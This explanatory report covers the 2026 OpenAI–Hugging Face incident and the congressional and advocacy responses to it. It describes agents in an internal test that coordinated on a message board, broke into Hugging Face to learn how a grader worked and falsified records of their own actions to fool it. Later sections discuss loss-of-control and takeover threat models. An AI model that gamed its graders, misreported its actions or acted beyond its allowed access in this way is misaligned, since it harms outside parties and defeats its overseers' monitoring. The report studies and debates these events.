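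They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of the board's work assignments while it was active. Until then, the public had heard of one or two agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had already described the board publicly at a security conference on August 5.

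In its first disclosure, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the test solutions. The reviewers instead thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it, which would be more worrying than looking up answers.

Agents also tried to falsify records of their actions because they expected the grader to read those records. About 7% of the transcripts contained some successful falsification. All the cases the reviewers found were small experiments. The reviewers saw no sign that an agent had hidden a major action this way, but they could not rule it out. The agents were trying to deceive the grader, not OpenAI's security staff, but staff who relied on the same records could also be misled.

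METR acknowledges that the review was limited. OpenAI chose the period it covered, June 26 to July 13, which left out the first message boards in May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own cluster. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the agents' behavior, which did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended or whether the company's response was adequate. The reviewers also did not examine how training had produced the behavior, and they could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

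OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text. METR said the company had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. It also said the reviewers had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this had affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stood by their findings.

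### The letters to Congress

The first of the major letters came on July 31, before the review, when more than 40 organizations signed an open letter from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). The other signers included AI safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute and Encode AI, climate campaigns, civil rights groups and an association of voice actors. The organizations asked Congress to investigate immediately and to examine whether the development and testing of frontier models need stronger legal safeguards and independent oversight. They also wanted states to keep the power to adopt stricter rules.

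The signers' main argument was about who bears the risk. OpenAI had designed the test, set the goals and controlled the safeguards, but the damage fell on a company that had agreed to none of it. This argument does not depend on forecasts about future AI. The letter is weaker where it cites, as further evidence, an earlier hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude. People directed that attack, so tighter containment of a developer's internal tests would not have stopped it.

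On August 10, House Democrats Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and Doris Matsui of California led 29 members in asking OpenAI's Sam Altman for the incident logs. Another letter, with 22 signers, went to Anthropic's Dario Amodei. A third, from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* counted 23 numbered questions in the letters to the companies, which had until August 24 to answer.

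By September the House was about to leave for a long campaign break. California Democrat Sam Liccardo drafted a letter asking Johnson to bring members back at once and keep them in session until Congress advanced "meaningful, bipartisan AI safeguards". When Axios obtained it on September 11, three other Democrats had signed: George Whitesides, Lori Trahan and Ted Lieu. The letter named two bipartisan bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as worth debating. It warned of large-scale cyberattacks and of AI helping to develop biological or chemical weapons, according to NBC Palm Springs' *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Cancel Recess Over AI Safety Concerns* (2026).

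Liccardo's letter responded most immediately to a public warning that week from current and former Anthropic researchers that AI could kill off humanity. The Hugging Face attack was only part of the background. Stan (2026), in *Action, not vacation*, reports that 107 House Democrats had signed by the time Liccardo sent the letter on September 16. Some Republicans had also suggested keeping Congress in session, but the final letter came only from Democrats, so Johnson could easily dismiss it seven weeks before an election.

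The September 15 letter had far fewer signers but came from both parties. Don Beyer of Virginia, co-chair of the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, led it. The other six Democrats were Trahan, Lieu, Sara Jacobs, Gabe Amo, Valerie Foushee and Veronica Escobar. The three Republicans were Jay Obernolte of California, Scott Franklin of Florida and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania. The signers wrote to Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, and relied heavily on the METR and Redwood review. MeriTalk reports that they repeated the review's figures and asked Congress to ensure that AI companies have "robust monitoring and independent oversight".

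The 19 Republicans who signed the May letter about Mythos did not ask for any requirements on developers. The incident seems to have moved only three Republicans toward binding rules. Obernolte and Franklin had already questioned the Commerce Department's handling of Fable 5 in June.

The ten members asked the House to take up legislation immediately, with special attention to critical infrastructure and the financial system. They pointed to dozens of bipartisan bills that committees had already reported. ExecutiveGov names four bills they wanted to advance, none of which would clearly have required OpenAI to monitor its agents during an internal test. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would have the Federal Trade Commission set standards for public reporting on matters such as training data. The CREATE AI Act would give researchers access to computing power. The other two bills deal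 with federal agencies' use of AI and with AI's environmental effects.

The state attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders a week later, after the House had left. News reports of September 24 put the number of states at 23, but ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI, warn of risks* (2026) lists 24, including New York, whose attorney general, Letitia James, led the effort. The District of Columbia and American Samoa also signed, for a total of 26. The coalition called itself bipartisan, although nearly all the states have Democratic attorneys general.

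Their letter was more specific than the others about what a law should contain. They wanted federal oversight of safety testing, led by experts and based on consistent benchmarks. They also wanted the government to lead the response to any incident and publish its findings, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026). The letter called for international cooperation on the pace of AI development and for safety decisions to be made by leaders who are free from pressure to maximize profit. Steele (2026) reports in *AGs Push Congress To Regulate AI But Not Preempt State Laws* that the letter opposed any federal override of state AI laws.

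The attorneys general called the agents' conduct a direct result of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for reaching a goal and penalizes failure. The evidence suggests a link but is less conclusive than their claim. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to its main model and that the training had reinforced the cheating, but it said only that this "may have contributed" to the attack. The outside reviewers did not study the question.

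### From an unnoticed attack to independent oversight

The September 15 letter argues for a law on the grounds that OpenAI failed to notice the attack. It concludes that Congress can't rely on companies' own testing and reporting, and that independent oversight is therefore necessary.

The premise is solid because it comes from OpenAI's own timeline, and a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing delay. The review did not assess OpenAI's detection or response.

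The review supports the distrust of self-reporting. Even an honest company can't report what it hasn't seen. OpenAI's first public account left out the scale of the attack, and the reviewers needed three visits because the 285 or so transcripts that OpenAI first selected for them were a small part of the relevant records. The falsified entries are another reason for caution. The letter also complained of "self-selected public reporting", which suggests that companies choose what to reveal, but the review contains little evidence of that in this case. METR described OpenAI as very forthcoming, and OpenAI published the signs it had missed in May.

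The case for independent oversight needs further argument, because outsiders can miss things too. If a law had required yearly audits and an auditor had visited OpenAI in April, the auditor would have found a sandbox that the company had tested and no message board, since the first messages appeared in May. Requiring companies to report serious incidents within three days of discovery would not have changed much either, because OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly two days after the alert.

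Other rules might have helped. A law could require developers to monitor internal tests of their most capable models and let an outside body check that the monitoring is running. If OpenAI's estimate is right, monitoring would have caught the agents before they reached Hugging Face. A law could also require companies to report near misses, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission. Someone outside OpenAI might then have learned of the events of late May, and preparing the report might have alerted the company's own security leaders.

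These rules would have to cover models that companies never release. The main model in the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a company could fully follow the White House's voluntary framework without submitting such a model.

The argument for independence is strongest after an incident. Lawmakers need to know whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, why the warnings in May went no further and whether the repairs will work. OpenAI's agreement with the reviewers excluded the questions about safeguards and repairs, and the events of May fell outside its dates. After a plane crash, the National Transportation Safety Board can demand the records it needs and does not depend on the airline to invite it back. A similar body for AI would not have to worry about future access, as METR did. The attorneys general's call for government-led investigations with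 public findings is the request in the letters best supported by what happened.

### The case for leaving it to the companies

Opponents of new rules can reasonably argue that the system worked without a federal law. Hugging Face stopped the attack, OpenAI disclosed its role, and outside researchers published 91 pages on what the agents did. Public Citizen accepts in its own letter that the incident was contained before it caused greater harm. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation and argued for openness and broad access to AI for defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

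OpenAI also changed its practices faster than Congress could have written a rule. It paused some training and began to require monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A badly designed law could make matters worse. If it fined companies for every admission, they might investigate less thoroughly and keep outside researchers away.

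But Hugging Face, the victim, was largely responsible for containing the attack. It has skilled security staff and its own AI tools, while a rural hospital might not have noticed the intruders at all. The agents kept going at OpenAI for another six days. OpenAI's disclosure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it, so OpenAI could not easily have stayed silent once it knew. Anthropic and Meta came forward afterward, which counts in favor of voluntary disclosure. The outside review happened because OpenAI agreed to it, and a company with more to hide could refuse.

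Some state law already applied. California was examining the incident and speeding up enforcement of its new AI safety laws, while New York was investigating OpenAI over possible risks to consumers, according to Infobae's *Una coalición de fiscales estatales de EEUU pide al Congreso una regulación* (2026). This gives opponents another argument that Congress need not hurry, but the attorneys general who enforce those laws wrote that federal oversight was urgently needed.

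In a September 14 post quoted in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), President Trump argued instead that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. The attorneys general noted that the agents' actions would probably have been crimes if a person had committed them. That suggests a gap in the criminal law, since federal hacking offenses generally require intent and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack. An export control like the one Commerce imposed in June would also fit poorly, because it restricts who has access to a model, and OpenAI's problem was what its agents did during a test.

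### What the House did before its recess

The House went home on Wednesday, September 16, the day Beyer's group released its letter, without passing any AI safety legislation. Johnson had planned a vote that week on a bill to stop data centers from raising household energy costs, but none on the safety of the models. House leaders had already canceled two weeks of work scheduled for late September, and FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that Johnson then canceled Thursday's votes. In the Senate, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had opened an investigation into the attack the week before.

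Johnson defended not acting by saying that AI companies could "self-police" and slow down without the government telling them to, and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. Neither the September 15 letter nor Liccardo's letter called for a moratorium, and the two bills named in Liccardo's letter would let development continue.

He also said that a bipartisan task force's 273-page report from December 2024 had prepared Congress well. Moments later, according to Shutt's *House leaves for break without action on AI, affordability*, he said that nobody yet knew what a law should look like, because members were not inside the frontier labs and lacked the latest information. That is a fair reason to hesitate over detailed technical standards, but a poor one to reject a law requiring the labs to tell the government what they know. Congress could have started with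 a short bill on incident reporting. The House was not due back until November 9, six days after the midterm elections.

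## What AI safety advocates ask Congress to do

Advocates began sending Washington proposals for an AI safety law in May, but House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that nobody yet knew what such a law should look like. Some of the proposals would have required a few weeks of testing from a cooperative company, while others would have shut down its main business.

### Two letters in May

On May 11, while the White House was still deciding whether to vet new models, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) sent Trump a plan for enforcing such vetting. The group's president, Brad Carson, argued that after Mythos the country could no longer rely on voluntary oversight led by developers. He wanted the largest developers to complete a federal evaluation and be cleared for release before they could win government contracts.

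The plan applied to any developer that spent at least $100 million a year on computing power for frontier training or earned at least $500 million a year from AI. California uses a similar threshold for safety reporting, according to *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* (Godoy, 2026). A threshold based on spending and revenue spares small companies and is fairly easy to check, but it could miss a company that cheaply copied a leading model through distillation.

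The administration could use contracts to act immediately, but only against companies that want federal business. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, whose model had caused the alarm. Carson probably had that dispute in mind when he proposed recusal rules for reviewers whose agency is in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the company under review.

Carson also asked Trump to work with Congress on a permanent enforcement office in the Commerce Department that could fine companies and refer deliberate violations to the Justice Department. He wanted the evaluations to cover chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as well as hacking. He also wanted developers to report serious incidents, since unauthorized users had gained access to Mythos even though it had not been publicly released. Three weeks later, Trump signed an order that covered only hacking and attached no condition to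 federal contracts.

More than 60 Trump allies, including Steve Bannon, asked for something stricter in a letter organized by the conservative group Humans First. They supported mandatory testing and "government approval" of potentially dangerous models before deployment, which amounts to licensing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026). They argued that companies racing to build such systems could not police themselves, and that the government already controls nuclear materials and certifies aircraft. The aviation comparison is only partly apt, because inspectors certify aircraft against detailed published standards and nobody had written comparable ones for AI models.

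### The September letter to the Senate

On September 16, the day the House left for its recess, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders John Thune and Chuck Schumer. The signers listed three terms they considered the minimum for the AI framework the Senate was working on (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

The signers wanted the government to set binding, enforceable safety standards instead of letting companies write their own. If a law only requires disclosure, a developer can comply by publishing a plan to test each model for help with biological weapons, even if the test is too easy. Under the signers' approach, an agency would decide what an adequate test is and could penalize a developer that failed to meet the standard.

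The signers also asked for mandatory audits by independent evaluators, both before a company deploys a model internally and before it sells it. The audits would also cover research prototypes like the one in the Hugging Face attack; the White House's voluntary framework leaves such prototypes out. The signers did not say who would choose or pay the auditors.

The signers' last term was that federal law set a floor, a minimum that states could exceed. If Congress required one audit a year, California could require a second but could not excuse a company from the first. The signers feared a trade in which Congress overrode strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal ones. The drawback of a floor is that companies would have to follow several sets of rules, and the White House asked for the opposite arrangement in its March framework. This is probably the hardest of the three terms for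 Republican leaders to accept.

The letter did not specify an agency or a threshold for which models to cover, and it did not ask for licensing or a pause. A bill with yearly audits and modest fines might meet its requests. That flexibility helps explain the range of signers. AI safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute (FLI) signed alongside Consumer Reports, the children's media group Common Sense Media, the government watchdog Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. Another signer was Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favors an international halt to development.

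The coalition's organizations represented a wide range of interests, but few of them are conservative. A declaration in March had drawn more support from the right. Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck endorsed it, along with the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several religious organizations, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*. But its 34 principles went well beyond frontier models, to matters such as labels on AI-generated content and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. Groups with such different politics can agree more easily that humans should stay in charge of AI than they can agree on a bill.

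In October, Guardrails Action warned politicians that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulations, according to *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026).

### The employees' request for a way to slow down

Some of the people building frontier models wanted the government to prepare for a slowdown. On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI research.

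The signers started from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do most of the work of building their more capable successors. They wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that if this happened, progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They argued that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the world has no way to slow down together. Because creating one would take time, they said the work has to begin before anyone knows whether it will be needed.

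AI company staff asked the government only for the ability to slow AI development, although Gold reported for CNN that they had urged a slowdown (*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Mowshowitz, who reprints their statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, considers this distinction essential to its success because people could sign without agreeing that it was time to slow down. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) also described a request for tools to use if a slowdown ever became necessary.

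The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser who had argued against licensing in April, signed as an OpenAI employee. He said he did not know whether a slowdown would be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent. The number of signers had reached 1,324 by August 2, according to Willison (2026).

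Those signers were still a small share of the workforce. In an early tally that Mowshowitz reproduces, Andrew Trask counted 546 at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google and its DeepMind lab, or about 10%, 3% and 2% of staff by LinkedIn's figures. Employees may have had many reasons not to sign, so the tally is weak evidence of what the rest thought. Senior researchers were heavily represented among the signers, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the request.

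Some advocates thought the statement too timid. Nate Soares of MIRI accused its signers of "softpedaling". They had written that a good outcome "is not guaranteed", but he said experts disagree over whether the chance of destroying civilization is 2–20% or above 90%. Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* raises a different objection. Its author used to recommend building a "pause button" but decided that this was inadequate if the companies' whole aim is to replace human workers. On that view, even a perfectly controllable AI would be objectionable.

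### Coxon's resignation and the executives' response

Jacob Coxon, who worked on training new models at Anthropic and previously worked at OpenAI, resigned on September 8 in a series of posts on X. He wrote that the two companies were racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he also called on other staff to rethink their work. The posts had more than 150 million views within two days.

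Coxon objected to the companies' conduct as much as to the technology. He said they were more focused on beating each other than on acting responsibly, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Forlini (2026) criticized him for not telling an anxious public what anyone should do about it. That was a fair criticism of his posts, though other people were already proposing remedies.

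Four days later, Coxon's former chief executive offered one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His other reason was the Hugging Face attack: he worried that within six to 12 months, agents as misaligned as those in the attack but more capable could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

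Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so they could check its training methods as well as its finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevents such agreements. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and Amodei called on governments to require other frontier companies to do the same.

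Amodei did not want to halt training. He thought the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to learn from. Studying their alignment, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and hack, which makes them worth studying, and an extra year or two of that work could greatly reduce the danger.

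OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said his company would accept embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model limits what criminals can do with it, but does much less to prevent loss of control, which can happen before release, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

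On November 30, Amodei turned his proposal into principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks for risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a wider policy of pacing. The first few overlap with the September 16 letter. The speed limit goes considerably further, because it would regulate how a company does research even if every finished model passed its audit.

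### The campaign for a freeze

Irreplaceable began its public campaign in late August with organizers from the climate groups Sunrise Movement and 350.org. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* announced an October 20 protest under the slogan "Freeze AI Now" with 18 partner organizations, including National Nurses United, the Women's March and Public Citizen, which had also signed the September letter to the Senate. In the first week of December, Irreplaceable started a seven-figure campaign for a halt to all frontier development.

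Its model is the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defense analyst, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Voters could understand the proposal without following technical arguments about particular missiles. The Nation's *Freeze AI!* reports that a freeze measure won 59% of the vote in three Massachusetts districts, in an area Ronald Reagan had carried. About a million people marched in New York in June 1982.

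Irreplaceable says that Washington and Moscow then "stepped back from the brink". Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, agrees instead with the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who called the freeze an idea of "unmatched strategic vacuity". Neither government adopted a freeze, but in 1987 they agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles. Historians still argue over how much credit the marchers deserve. The movement is better evidence that a simple demand can attract a very large coalition than that a government will carry it out.

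The group's timetable also doesn't match its slogan. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* calls for a shared federal agenda in 2027, pressure on candidates in 2028 and binding regulations by January 1, 2030. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, wrote that many experts considered an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI progress, plausible within two years. The plan is realistic about how long it takes to build a movement, but if an intelligence explosion happens that soon, the rules would arrive too late.

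Irreplaceable recruits people through anger about electricity bills, layoffs and the effects of AI on children. FLI used a similar approach in an $8 million advertising campaign that began early in 2026. In one advertisement, it asked whether the next generation would grow up with real friends, teachers and first dates (Combs, 2026, *'Protect what's human'*). Many more people care about these issues than about recursive self-improvement. But someone who joined over electricity bills might be content with a law on data centers, which would do little to keep frontier models under control.

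### The Sanders and Casar bill

The strongest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced on September 3 and introduced on September 23. It would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules and a review process. After that, companies would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

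A person who violated the ban or the pause could spend up to 20 years in prison. A company would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution. The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of abilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. The United States would seek agreements to ban superintelligence worldwide.

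Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence between announcing their bill and introducing it. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, they first described a system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. A prosecutor could have argued that models already on sale met that description. The introduced version required a system to exceed human performance across most domains, according to the press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

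The bill also covers any system capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Officials could hardly test for that directly, so they would have to infer it from other abilities. The sponsors' summary gives no fixed end date for the pause, so its length would depend on how quickly a new department could hire staff and write rules. People who think the companies are close to building something uncontrollable may see the lack of an end date as a strength.

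A few employees of the affected companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, objected to playing games with a technology that could turn out very well or very badly. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) took the bill as a sign that Sanders saw an audience for much more aggressive policy, and noted that he and Bannon both already opposed data centers.

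### How advocates think people could lose control

The argument begins with how developers train frontier models. They reward outputs that score well rather than writing goals into the code, and the model acquires whatever tendencies earn the reward. A model that has learned to help people and one that has learned to get high scores will behave alike on most training tasks, so the developer can't tell from the scores which one it has built. The two behave differently when a high score conflicts with what the developer wants, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked another company to learn about a grader.

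More testing helps, but it has limits. A Google DeepMind researcher who signed the July statement as Xerxes wrote that we can test whether an AI behaves well, but cannot yet test whether it will keep doing so "when it matters". The most important situations, such as one in which a model could actually escape human control, are the hardest to stage safely and convincingly.

Recursive self-improvement would leave less time to find and correct mistakes. Suppose one generation of models takes 12 months to build and each generation halves the time needed for the next. Ten generations would take just under two years, and the last five would arrive within about three weeks. People could not study one model properly before its successor replaced it, and AI systems would be doing most of the checking. It is doubtful that development time would keep halving, because experiments need chips and electricity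 and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Advocates answer that even a much weaker acceleration could overwhelm safety work that is already behind.

Companies that see the danger might continue anyway because of competition. A company that slowed down alone would lose customers and investors to its rival, though both could be safer and keep their market share if they slowed down together. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed in July, compared the approaching acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that nobody was willing to stop alone. Advocates therefore want a rule that binds every company, though a national law would not bind foreign competitors.

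The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that safety research will stay behind, because AI agents can speed up that research too. A slowdown helps only if researchers learn enough in the extra time, which Amodei thinks they would. An advocate of a permanent ban has to believe either that researchers would not learn enough or that superintelligence is undesirable even if people can control it.

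### The estimates and the case against them

Advocates often cite risk estimates from people inside the industry. On the day Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He later said he considered today's models low risk and was worried about future systems that repeatedly improve themselves, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*.

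In 2025 Amodei gave his best-known estimate, a 1 in 4 chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that building superintelligence was like Russian roulette. One bullet in a six-chamber revolver would put the odds at about 17%, but he seems to have meant that building it is reckless more than to give exact odds.

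None of these people measured the risk, and Sanger and Volz wrote that it is impossible to know whether Hubinger's estimate is right. His job gives him unusually good evidence about how models misbehave, but that is far from evidence about whether civilization will survive them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the September letter, called his own probabilities for how the world will handle AI "just guesses" when he revised them after the July statement.

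Soares replies that the disagreement is itself a reason to act, because the authorities would close a bridge at once if engineers argued over whether it had a 2% or a 90% chance of collapsing. Closing a bridge makes sense in that case because drivers can take another route and engineers know how to inspect it. Shutting down frontier AI would have larger downsides, and opponents don't accept that the people giving high estimates are comparable to qualified inspectors.

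Amodei's reply is better. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern AI, and rejects the idea that it is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. A single percentage leaves out the part of the risk that Congress can affect. Knowing how much an audit or a speed limit lowers the risk would be more useful, although nobody has measured that either.

### Whether the alarm was staged

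David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told Fox News that Coxon's warnings were part of a coordinated media operation "designed to scare the public" and bring about onerous regulation. Nvidia's Jensen Huang blamed the cybersecurity industry for stirring up fear. Hubinger, Gao, Amodei and Altman all spoke publicly within six days of Coxon's posts, which fits Sacks's claim, but a post with 150 million views would produce much the same pattern without coordination.

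Coxon answered the charge of self-interest by saying that he left Anthropic before any of his equity vested. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that vesting would have begun two months later. Giving up the equity makes it unlikely that he was trying to inflate the company's value. He could still have coordinated with campaigners, but Sanger and Volz report no evidence from Sacks that he did.

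Suspicion of the executives is more reasonable. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes a tension between its warnings and its need for investors. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* notes that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier. An agreement to slow down might protect their lead, and a rule requiring costly evaluators is easier for them to meet than for a newcomer. Lawmakers should examine Amodei's proposals with these interests in mind.

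The same motive cannot explain Soares, Sanders or Irreplaceable, whose proposals would destroy much of the leading companies' value. But Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* reports that Irreplaceable offered organizers $2,000 a week, had not disclosed its donors and employed a strategist who also worked for the Center for AI Safety. Paid organizers are common in American politics and do not show that the protesters' fears are insincere. Still, Irreplaceable accuses the industry of buying influence, and it would be more convincing if it named its own funders.

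### Whether anyone could enforce a halt

Trump objects that China would carry on. When asked in September about human extinction, he said he had no such concerns and worried instead about what would happen if the United States didn't "win AI". Amodei also considers a halt infeasible, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. His plan for slowing down includes tighter export controls on advanced chips to preserve the US lead. That may make the last of his three steps harder. The Chinese newspaper Global Times described his proposal as an attempt to curb China's development through technological barriers.

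The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* judges the idea of an AI treaty by the record of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. There were five recognized nuclear powers when that treaty took effect, and four more countries have since acquired the bomb. The article credits American security guarantees, more than the treaty, with persuading allies not to build their own. Nine nuclear powers is a fairly good result given that President Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but a similar result for AI would be much worse if a single uncontrolled superintelligence were enough to cause a catastrophe.

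Advocates have started to work on enforcement. In October, more than two dozen academics proposed a pause of perhaps ten years that would be built into the hardware. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models but lack operations needed for training. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, two of the academics, explained the plan in the Nautilus article *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. People could keep using the AI they already have, which would reduce the economic cost. Governments could apply pressure to the few companies that dominate much of the chip supply chain.

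A production ban would leave existing training chips in data centers, so governments would also have to find and monitor them. China would have to agree to the ban or be unable to make the chips itself. This would demand much more of the US and China than their main AI safety agreement so far, an incident-reporting hotline that the White House announced in September.

The doubts about China apply much less to the September 16 letter. An American agency could audit a model trained in California whether or not Beijing did anything similar. Opponents can still argue that audits would slow American companies, but they would need to show that the delay would be long enough for the United States to lose its lead.

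## Hawley and Blumenthal: mandatory evaluation and legal liability

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025, about a year before the September 2026 letter asked the Senate for binding standards. The bill would require government testing of frontier models. In the fall of 2026, Hawley also proposed making companies legally responsible when their AI agents break into someone's computers.

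### What the evaluation bill would require

The bill applies to AI systems that take more than 10^26 calculations to train, the same threshold as the reporting requirement in Biden's 2023 order. Anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in commerce counts as its developer, and a company's duties could begin when it takes steps to start training. Officials could therefore examine a model months before its release. They might not be able to examine a research prototype like the main model in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never intended to release that model and could argue that it was not for use in commerce.

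This threshold, like one based on spending, could miss a model that a developer copied cheaply from another. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

The Department of Energy, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories and has experience with classified work, would have 90 days to set up the testing program. Developers would have to take part and, if the department asked, hand over the system's code, training data and weights, along with details of its design and training. Under the voluntary agreements with CAISI, a company can refuse any of this. The department's copies would give foreign spies another place to steal the weights from.

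A developer that refused to take part could not sell the system, publish its weights or give outsiders access to it. It would also pay a fine of at least $1 million a day, and the bill sets no maximum. At the minimum rate, a year of fines would total $365 million, which is in the same range as the cost of building a leading model.

A developer that cooperated could release its model regardless of the test results. The department would send the developer a formal report on the risks and recommend ways to contain them, but could not require the developer to follow the recommendations.

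The tests would estimate how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Under the bill, these incidents include loss of control, attempts to deceive developers, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and a "significant erosion" of civil liberties, competition and labor markets. Testers in a classified laboratory would probably struggle to measure a model's effect on the labor market.

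The bill's definition of loss of control is very broad, covering any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction". A chatbot that wrote 600 words when someone asked for 500 would arguably qualify. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research compared this definition with others, several of which apply only when people have no clear way to regain control. They warned that without an agreed definition, officials may raise the alarm over minor events and make people more skeptical of serious ones. However, the bill's definition only affects what the department tests for, and no penalty depends on it.

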